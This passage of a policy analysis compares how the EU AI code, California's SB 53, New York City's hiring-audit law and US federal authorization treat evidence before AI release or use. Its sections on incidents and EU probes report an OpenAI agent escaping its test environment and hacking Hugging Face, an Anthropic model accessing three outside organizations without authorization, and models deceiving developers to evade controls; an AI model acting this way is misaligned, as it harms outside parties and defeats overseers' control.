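The model report includes any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains whether and how their input influenced the decision. The company doesn't have to follow their advice. If an evaluator objected to the 100-person study, the company could still release the model, but the AI Office would normally be able to see both the objection and the release.

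A second exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company has to find that the new model has no materially different way to cause harm, scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model may have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out. In the second case, the company must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

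For those older models, a past release takes the place of an assessment unless there is evidence to the contrary. This presumption is generous, but it should matter less and less for the most capable new models, which usually outscore anything that was on sale in mid-2025.

### What signing the code establishes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A signature shows that someone with the authority to bind the company has promised that it will follow the code. The company can withdraw its signature at any time.

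Actually following the code establishes more, but doesn't prove that the company has complied with the law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge adds that adherence brings no legal presumption of conformity. A provider of a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is therefore in a stronger legal position than a model developer that follows the code.

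The practical benefit of signing the code is lighter scrutiny from the European Commission. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, and describes them as enjoying "increased trust". Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, such as comparing their own measures with the code's, and may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

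The Commission's reason is that it knows more about companies that report under the code. That is a fair reason to trust a company that files full reports, but a poor one to trust a company just for signing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives another reason to value adherence. It judges that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

### SB 53 and the ban on false statements

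California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. The statute, archived as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

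Large developers have to publish a framework on their websites. According to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen, the framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its models from attack and governs itself. The company reviews the framework every year and can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

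When a large developer releases a model, it also publishes a transparency report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report must disclose the results of the company's risk assessments, the steps it took under its framework, and the involvement of outside evaluators "if any". The system card that many developers already publish with a new model meets the requirement if it contains this information. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. If evaluators did take part, disclosing their involvement shows that a review happened, but that review may have been very critical.

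About every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries stay confidential, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. According to Mayer Brown (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Each report includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use.

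The EU code is more demanding about incident reporting. A signatory must file an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must later supply a root cause analysis, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed.

SB 53's main protection against bad evidence is its ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban applies to what any covered developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk, and to what large developers say about whether they follow their frameworks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the ban during drafting by exempting statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. They also cut the maximum civil penalty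 from $10 million to $1 million.

The company with the biology study could satisfy this ban by truthfully publishing the group sizes, the six-point gain and its decision to release the model, even if the test was weak. The ban does not require the company to show that 100 people per group were enough or that 15 points was a reasonable threshold.

If the company had run three such studies and published the most reassuring one as if it were the only one, the statement would probably be misleading. The ban therefore protects authenticity, including against selective reporting. It can also cover exaggerated claims about relevance. A company that wrote that its study "rules out" dangerous help would be claiming much more than the confidence interval supports, and might struggle to defend that claim as reasonable. But it could fix the problem by softening the sentence, without running a better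 study.

SB 53 therefore has a gap at warranted reliance, because it doesn't require anyone to establish that the evidence is good enough for the decision. The gap becomes conflation if a company or customer treats compliance as a sign that a model is safe.

### The case for "trust but verify"

The best defense of this design is that lawmakers did not know enough to set a standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes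 from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the 100-person study. Nobody in 2025 could have specified the right sample size for every dangerous capability, and a number fixed in law would have become outdated. Published studies at least let outsiders argue about what would be enough.

The defense depends on the verification, though, and the Carnegie paper finds the law incomplete there. It concludes that California will need to strengthen the network of people and organizations able to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state must also prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, the paper adds. Several of its authors are close to the institutions concerned. Ziosi was a vice-chair for the EU code's safety chapter, and two others have since moved to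 the California Office of Emergency Services and to Anthropic. They broadly support the approach, so their criticisms deserve some weight.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) is harsher. It quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which that report illustrates with the tobacco industry's distortion of evidence. ARI argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

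That seems right, because the state needs some reason to suspect that a report is false, and most of its information comes from the company. A whistleblower could provide that reason, and according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law lets whistleblowers tell the attorney general about violations. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and contractors may include some of the outside testers best placed to notice a misleading report.

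The incident rules have a similar gap. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so this one may well not have counted.

California has started to address the shortage of evaluators. CIO Dive reports that Newsom has signed SB 813, which covers how independent organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

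### Release without a license

Neither regime requires a developer to get a license before it releases a model. Under the EU code, the developer must send the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the market, but the office does not approve the report. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late, though it must still send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials might therefore not see the detailed test results until three weeks after the public starts using the model. In California, the developer publishes its transparency report when it releases the model.

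Under both the EU code and SB 53, the developer authorizes the model's release. Neither regime conflates the filing of a report with a finding that the model is safe. A signatory of the EU code has to argue that the evidence justifies release, while a developer in California only has to describe its evidence and its decision truthfully.

### What the Commission can do afterwards

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it requested from the company is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

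The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

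This power lets the state produce its own evidence rather than only read a company's report. If officials doubted the biology study, they could run a larger one. SB 53 grants no such power.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request safeguards where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can also restrict a model's availability or have the developer withdraw or recall it. If the company offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding.

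Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but in an urgent case the Commission can order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The level of proof varies with the decision. A prima facie finding is enough for an emergency order, whereas a fine requires preliminary findings and at least 21 days for the company to respond. Relying on a prima facie finding is warranted in an emergency because briefly delaying a release does much less harm than the order is meant to prevent. A recall cannot retrieve copies of a model whose weights the public has already downloaded.

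Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. How well the Commission can use these powers depends partly on its staff, and the drafters of the safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

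The first cases concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations, both during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests under the new rules covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

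On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and opening investigations would not be such a finding.

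It is unclear whether the law covers the incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing before release outside the Commission's authority. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The code's text supports the second reading. Signatories, including both companies, recognize that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, before it goes on the market. They also agree to run models inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments that should stop a model from copying itself out. But the Commission describes the code as creating no obligations beyond those in the Act. If the Act exempts testing, a company could have broken its promises under the code without breaking the law.

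Under the code, a serious incident or near miss involving one model is a ground for updating the report on a similar model already on sale. The escape of an unreleased model could therefore undermine a company's stated reasons for thinking its released models are safe. The Commission may be able to ask whether the company reassessed those models, even if it had no authority over the test where the escape happened.

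## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) requires employers to get an outside bias audit of a CV-screening tool before using it, whereas the EU will let the company that builds such a tool assess it. The New York law took effect in July 2023, after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

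### What an employer needs before using a tool

The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software meets this second condition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight.

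A covered employer needs a bias audit less than a year old to use the tool. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer must then publish a summary on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

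The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### The impact ratio and the missing pass mark

The main number in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. Then

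impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.40, or 0.60. The auditor also calculates ratios for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women.

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 suggests a hiring practice has an adverse impact on a group. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the difference should also be statistically significant, with a test statistic of at least 1.96. In this example the statistic is about 2.4, so the tool fails both tests. If it had selected 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.60, but the statistic would be only 1.2 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

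Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that has published an impact ratio of 0.60 and sent its notices has complied and can use the tool. One of the city's worked examples, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, although there are only 12 of them. The rules don't require the employer to do anything about that ratio.

Under this law, a completed review is enough to permit use, whatever the reviewer found. The rule is public, but no audit result can overturn it, so it isn't a presumption like the one behind the EU's CE mark. By the test in the first section, the law conflates review with authorization. It does so only narrowly, because it never declares an audited tool fair and leaves courts free to stop the tool's use under discrimination law.

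### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that chose applicants by coin toss would be worthless to the employer, but given enough applicants, its impact ratios would be close to 1.00. A ratio of 0.60 also doesn't show whether the applicants the tool selected would do the job well. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), considers the lasting question in civil rights law to be whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to answer that question or to look at age or disability.

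For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is a perfect 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, all of them could be men.

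Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Some auditors do more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), for example, adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required statistics.

### Pooled data and test data

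An audit normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. The records can come from several employers. An employer can rely on an audit that uses pooled data if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling can hide a problem completely. Suppose the employer in the example above shares a vendor with a larger company:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
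|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer B | 160 of 400 | 176 of 400 | 0.91 (men) |
| Pooled audit | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 |

Both employers can publish the pooled result. The figures are genuine and correctly calculated, but they are poor evidence of how the tool treats women who apply to Employer A.

Bommasani and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers around the world, screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. With all applications pooled, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the ratios for every other racial group were also above 0.80. When the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data had an adverse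 impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

Only about 40% of the applicants had stated their race, and the study could not measure whether the tools picked good employees. The study is still strong evidence against relying on a pooled ratio. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately and point out that the city's worked example seems to merge data from different employers.

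If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data instead, but the summary must explain why and say where the data came from. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found test data in 16% of the published reports they collected. In some cases the auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit provides no information about the tool, even if it fully discloses its method.

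Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. The city's first worked example leaves out 250 applicants for this reason and gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the true ratio would be 0.51. This assumption is extreme, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge of their own version of the calculation. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.

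Vendors don't always mention such limits. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the audit's public version. The vendor treats a completed review as grounds for relying on the tool, a broader conflation than the one in the law.

### How many audits employers have published

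Wright and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure compliance, in the months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It might also have an audit and be hiding it. Two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

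Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and spent hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports from 31 organizations, containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, so a job seeker could no longer compare the two.

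The reports also contained errors that a competent reader at the city could have caught. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. The law requires employers to publish the date they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to Wright and colleagues, enforcement depends on complaints, but the people best placed to complain may not know that a tool screened them. As of June 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

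In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. The Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit.

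The 17 instances are only potential violations, but they weaken the most charitable explanation for the low counts, which is that nearly every employer that disclosed nothing falls outside the law. The department reviewed the same companies and missed almost all of these instances.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a research division for data-heavy investigations, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. But Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement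 Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that Levine's first initiatives concerned consumer fees and subscription traps. It is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study and public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Letting others act on the results

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that the city meant the audit only to give other people a number to use in their own judgments. On this view, job seekers can avoid an employer with a bad ratio, and the fear of publishing one should push vendors to build fairer tools. The law expressly preserves candidates' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights. A woman rejected by the tool in the example could take the published ratio of 0.60 to a lawyer. As Bommasani and colleagues note, evidence of adverse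 impact can be enough to start an investigation, though it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. The question of whether the tool measures what the job requires would then come up.

This division of labor is respectable, and the published audits contain some of the information it needs. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the 116 audits, so some employers do publish unflattering results. Some of those ratios will reflect small groups and chance, and pooling data across employers makes it hard for a lawyer to know whether a ratio describes the employer she wants to sue.

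But 31 organizations is a small number for a city of New York's size, and employers with the worst results have the most to gain from not publishing them. Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost an employer far more than the city's fines, and a published audit may help the other side bring one. An employer that expects a ratio of 0.60 therefore has good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Outsiders can act only on published results, which are probably better than the unpublished ones.

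Challenging discrimination under federal law is also getting harder. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact, which let people challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even if nobody intended it. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), so an employer there can't comply merely by reporting a disparity.

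Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using such tools altogether, even without enforcement. A count of audits would miss this possible effect of Local Law 144. Whether these employers' applicants are better off depends on how fairly human recruiters choose, and no law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for recruiters' decisions.

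## Authorization of AI systems in US federal agencies

Before a US federal agency puts a computer system into operation, including an AI system, a senior official must consider the findings of an assessment and decide whether the risk is acceptable. New York City, by contrast, lets an employer use a hiring tool once an auditor has examined it, whatever the auditor found.

The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* divides it into seven steps: prepare, categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system and monitor it. Controls are safeguards against security and privacy risks, such as encryption, limits on who can log in and procedures for restoring lost data.

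### From controls to a signature

A federal agency might want to rank job applicants with the CV-screening tool from the earlier sections, which runs in the vendor's data center. Agency staff would first estimate how much harm a leak or failure could do, then choose controls to match and put them in place. An assessor would test whether the controls work and write a report. NIST calls for an independent assessor if the potential harm is moderate or high.

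Weaknesses the agency hasn't fixed go into a plan of action, with dates for fixing them. In the current edition of the framework, NIST moved this plan from the authorize step to the assess step, which in effect makes it part of the findings rather than the decision.

The authorizing official then receives the security and privacy plan, the assessor's report, the plan of action and a summary. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the authorize step provides accountability by requiring a senior official to determine whether the risk is acceptable. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the authorizing official is the chief information officer. A contractor can assess a system, but only a federal employee can authorize it. Tenable's *Security Authorization*, which reproduces an older NIST control, describes authorization as a management decision that explicitly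 accepts the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation.

### Authorizing a system after a bad report

In the invented case, the assessor reports that the tool's security logs don't reach the agency's security team, so an intruder might go unnoticed. The vendor needs six months to fix this. The authorizing official puts the chance of a serious breach in that time at 2% and the cost at $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Screening applications by hand for six months would cost an extra $300,000. She authorizes the tool on condition that the vendor connects the logs within six months.

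Her decision is consistent with the report. The assessor found that a control does not work, and the official found that the agency can do without it for six months. At another agency, whose applicants include undercover agents, the same breach might cost $50 million. The expected loss would then be $1 million, and the official there should refuse authorization, even though the report is the same.

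The unfavorable finding stays in the package with her decision, so if a breach happens, investigators can see what information she had when she signed. Real officials seldom have such figures, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone read the report.

### What one agency can take from another

FedRAMP certifies cloud services so that federal agencies can share one assessment instead of each examining the same vendor from scratch. The White House set it up in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) now runs it. In 2025, FedRAMP began to prioritize AI services, including ChatGPT.

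A certification doesn't authorize an agency to use the service. FedRAMP describes it as reusable evidence about the provider, and each agency still has to authorize its own system, of which the cloud service is one part. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* explains how to divide the work. Applied to the CV tool, the division looks roughly like this:

| Matter | What the agency can take from the FedRAMP package | What the agency must establish itself |
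|---|---|---|
| Logins | Evidence that the service controls access securely | That its own staff accounts connect properly |
| Security logs | Evidence that the service records the right events | That the records reach its own security team |
| Known weaknesses | The assessment results and known risks | Whether it can accept those risks for applicants' data |
| Use | Which features the certification covers | Whether to use the tool for hiring, and with what restrictions |

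The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 requires agencies to presume that the provider's part of this evidence is adequate. Under a 2024 memorandum by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), this presumption lasts only while the provider maintains its certification. An agency can ask the provider for clarification at any time. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, an agency can demand further evidence only if its head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP.

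This is a presumption in the sense used in the first section, because the rule is public and an agency can overcome it. It makes an assessment a little harder to doubt, but it saves agencies from repeating every one. It applies only to the evidence about the provider, so the agency still makes its own decision about risk. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification Memo* (2026) also separates buying a service from using it. Whether or not a service is certified when the department buys it, the service must meet the department's own authorization requirements before it goes into operation.

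FedRAMP used to call its certifications "authorizations". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government believed that an authorization was a blanket acceptance of risk for the whole federal government. The program changed the word so that people would not confuse its certificate with an agency's decision. It also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D, which describe how much assurance information a provider supplies and how often. Each agency still has to categorize its own system.

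The new rules took effect on July 4, 2026, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP is also moving to a form of certification called 20x, in which providers generate much of their security evidence automatically. It announced the first full 20x certification in Class C on November 2, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). Automation should make the evidence more current and harder to embellish by hand, but it can't ensure that the evidence is relevant to an agency's own use of the service.

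### Microsoft's GCC High

A ProPublica investigation describes an authorization that followed a very unfavorable review. GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorized it in early 2020, and FedRAMP's reviewers then spent years trying to find out how it encrypts data moving between servers. By October 2023 they had worked 480 hours without getting the diagrams they wanted, and FedRAMP ended the review.

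A new team restarted the review of Microsoft's GCC High in 2024 and finished reviewing two of its many services. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. Microsoft says that it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its liaison with FedRAMP said there was no standard for the diagrams. Kratos, the firm that Microsoft paid to assess the product, stands by its assessment.

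FedRAMP was open about the review's findings when it authorized GCC High. It attached conditions and a cover report that listed deficiencies and warned of unknown risks. Its reason for authorizing the service was that refusing would disrupt the agencies already using it. That is a legitimate consideration, like the $300,000 in the invented case. But the official in that case also had an estimate of the chance of a breach, whereas one GCC High reviewer had told the Justice Department, "We can't even quantify the unknowns."

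Reliance was also circular. Other agencies took the Justice Department's authorization as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and FedRAMP then authorized it mainly because those agencies were using it. For an agency deciding whether to adopt the product, its wide use is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

Officials have disagreed about what FedRAMP is for. OMB's 2024 memorandum, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, called for an expert program able to "analyze and validate the security claims" of providers. GSA told ProPublica that the program's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". GSA's version more clearly separates providing evidence from deciding whether to rely on it. But it only works if agencies can evaluate the evidence, and ProPublica reports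 that they often lack the staff to do so.

### Testing and risk acceptance for high-impact AI

The CV tool could pass every security check and still rank women below equally qualified men. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers this kind of risk. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

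Under the memorandum, certain uses of AI are presumed to be high-impact, including screening applicants for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, for example by showing that recruiters give the tool's score little weight. A New York employer can use much the same argument to avoid Local Law 144 without telling anyone, but a federal agency must publish a summary of the determination, and its chief AI officer can reverse it.

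Before deploying a high-impact tool, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the vendor won't give access to the model, the agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or send the vendor test data and get results back. Sending the data provides weaker evidence of authenticity because the vendor runs the test. The memorandum also recommends checking that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data.

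The agency must also write an impact assessment, covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, whether the data suit that purpose, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment for gaps. The agency files the reviewer's comments and sends them to the person who will accept the risk, who must sign.

The reviewer might notice that the agency tested the tool on applications for office jobs but plans to use it on applications for nursing jobs. The official could restrict the tool to office jobs, order another test or sign the authorization anyway, but she would see the objection before deciding.

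M-25-21 sets weaker requirements for the quality of the evidence. It sets no pass mark for the tests and doesn't require the official to respond to the reviewer. It also encourages agencies to give the decision to someone accountable for the results the AI is meant to deliver. That person understands the consequences of a delay, but will often be the one who wanted the tool.

Accepting the risk of an AI use does not replace the security authorization. The memorandum calls the two processes separate, so the agency in the example needs one signature to use the tool for hiring and another to connect it to its network. Because a tool can be fair without being secure, or the reverse, the agency could get one signature and not the other.

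### Waivers and pilots

An agency's chief AI officer, and nobody else, can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

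A waiver of independent review lets an agency authorize an AI system without it, but leaves a record that the review did not happen and why. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

Each agency also publishes an annual inventory of its AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires information on waivers as well, but lets agencies consolidate their reporting on some widely used commercial AI.

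### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the minimum practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what 28 agencies told its reporters or posted that month.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading breast exams. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor stated that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. The rule evidently had some effect, but a completed field shows only that the agency reports having taken a step, such as testing, and not how well it did so.

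Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. The changes removed the obligation to test, but they may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights.

NASA's spokesperson said that the agency's one high-impact use of AI had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. By the test in the first section, this is conflation, because the spokesperson treated the use as compliant without a required step. The Department of Energy had one of the few waivers, which covered independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos. The department did not class that tool as high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

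Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop. Homeland Security uses a face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, in law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but the deadline had been public for a year.

### Paperwork and continuous monitoring

Tony Sager, a former National Security Agency computer scientist, told ProPublica that people have for years equated the FedRAMP process with actual security, and called the result "security theater". FedRAMP has conceded part of this criticism. It stopped having providers keep plans of action because, it said, they mostly used the plans to accept weaknesses for long periods. Providers now list "accepted weaknesses" instead. The new name is more accurate, but a list of accepted weaknesses puts less pressure on providers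 than a list of repairs with dates. Agencies still keep plans of action for the problems they are responsible for.

A security authorization also certifies controls, and good controls are weak evidence of how a model behaves. M-25-21 fills much of this gap for high-impact uses, but an agency that classifies a tool as lower-risk can authorize it without testing its decisions. In a 2026 review of the related problem of privacy, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified in government use of AI.

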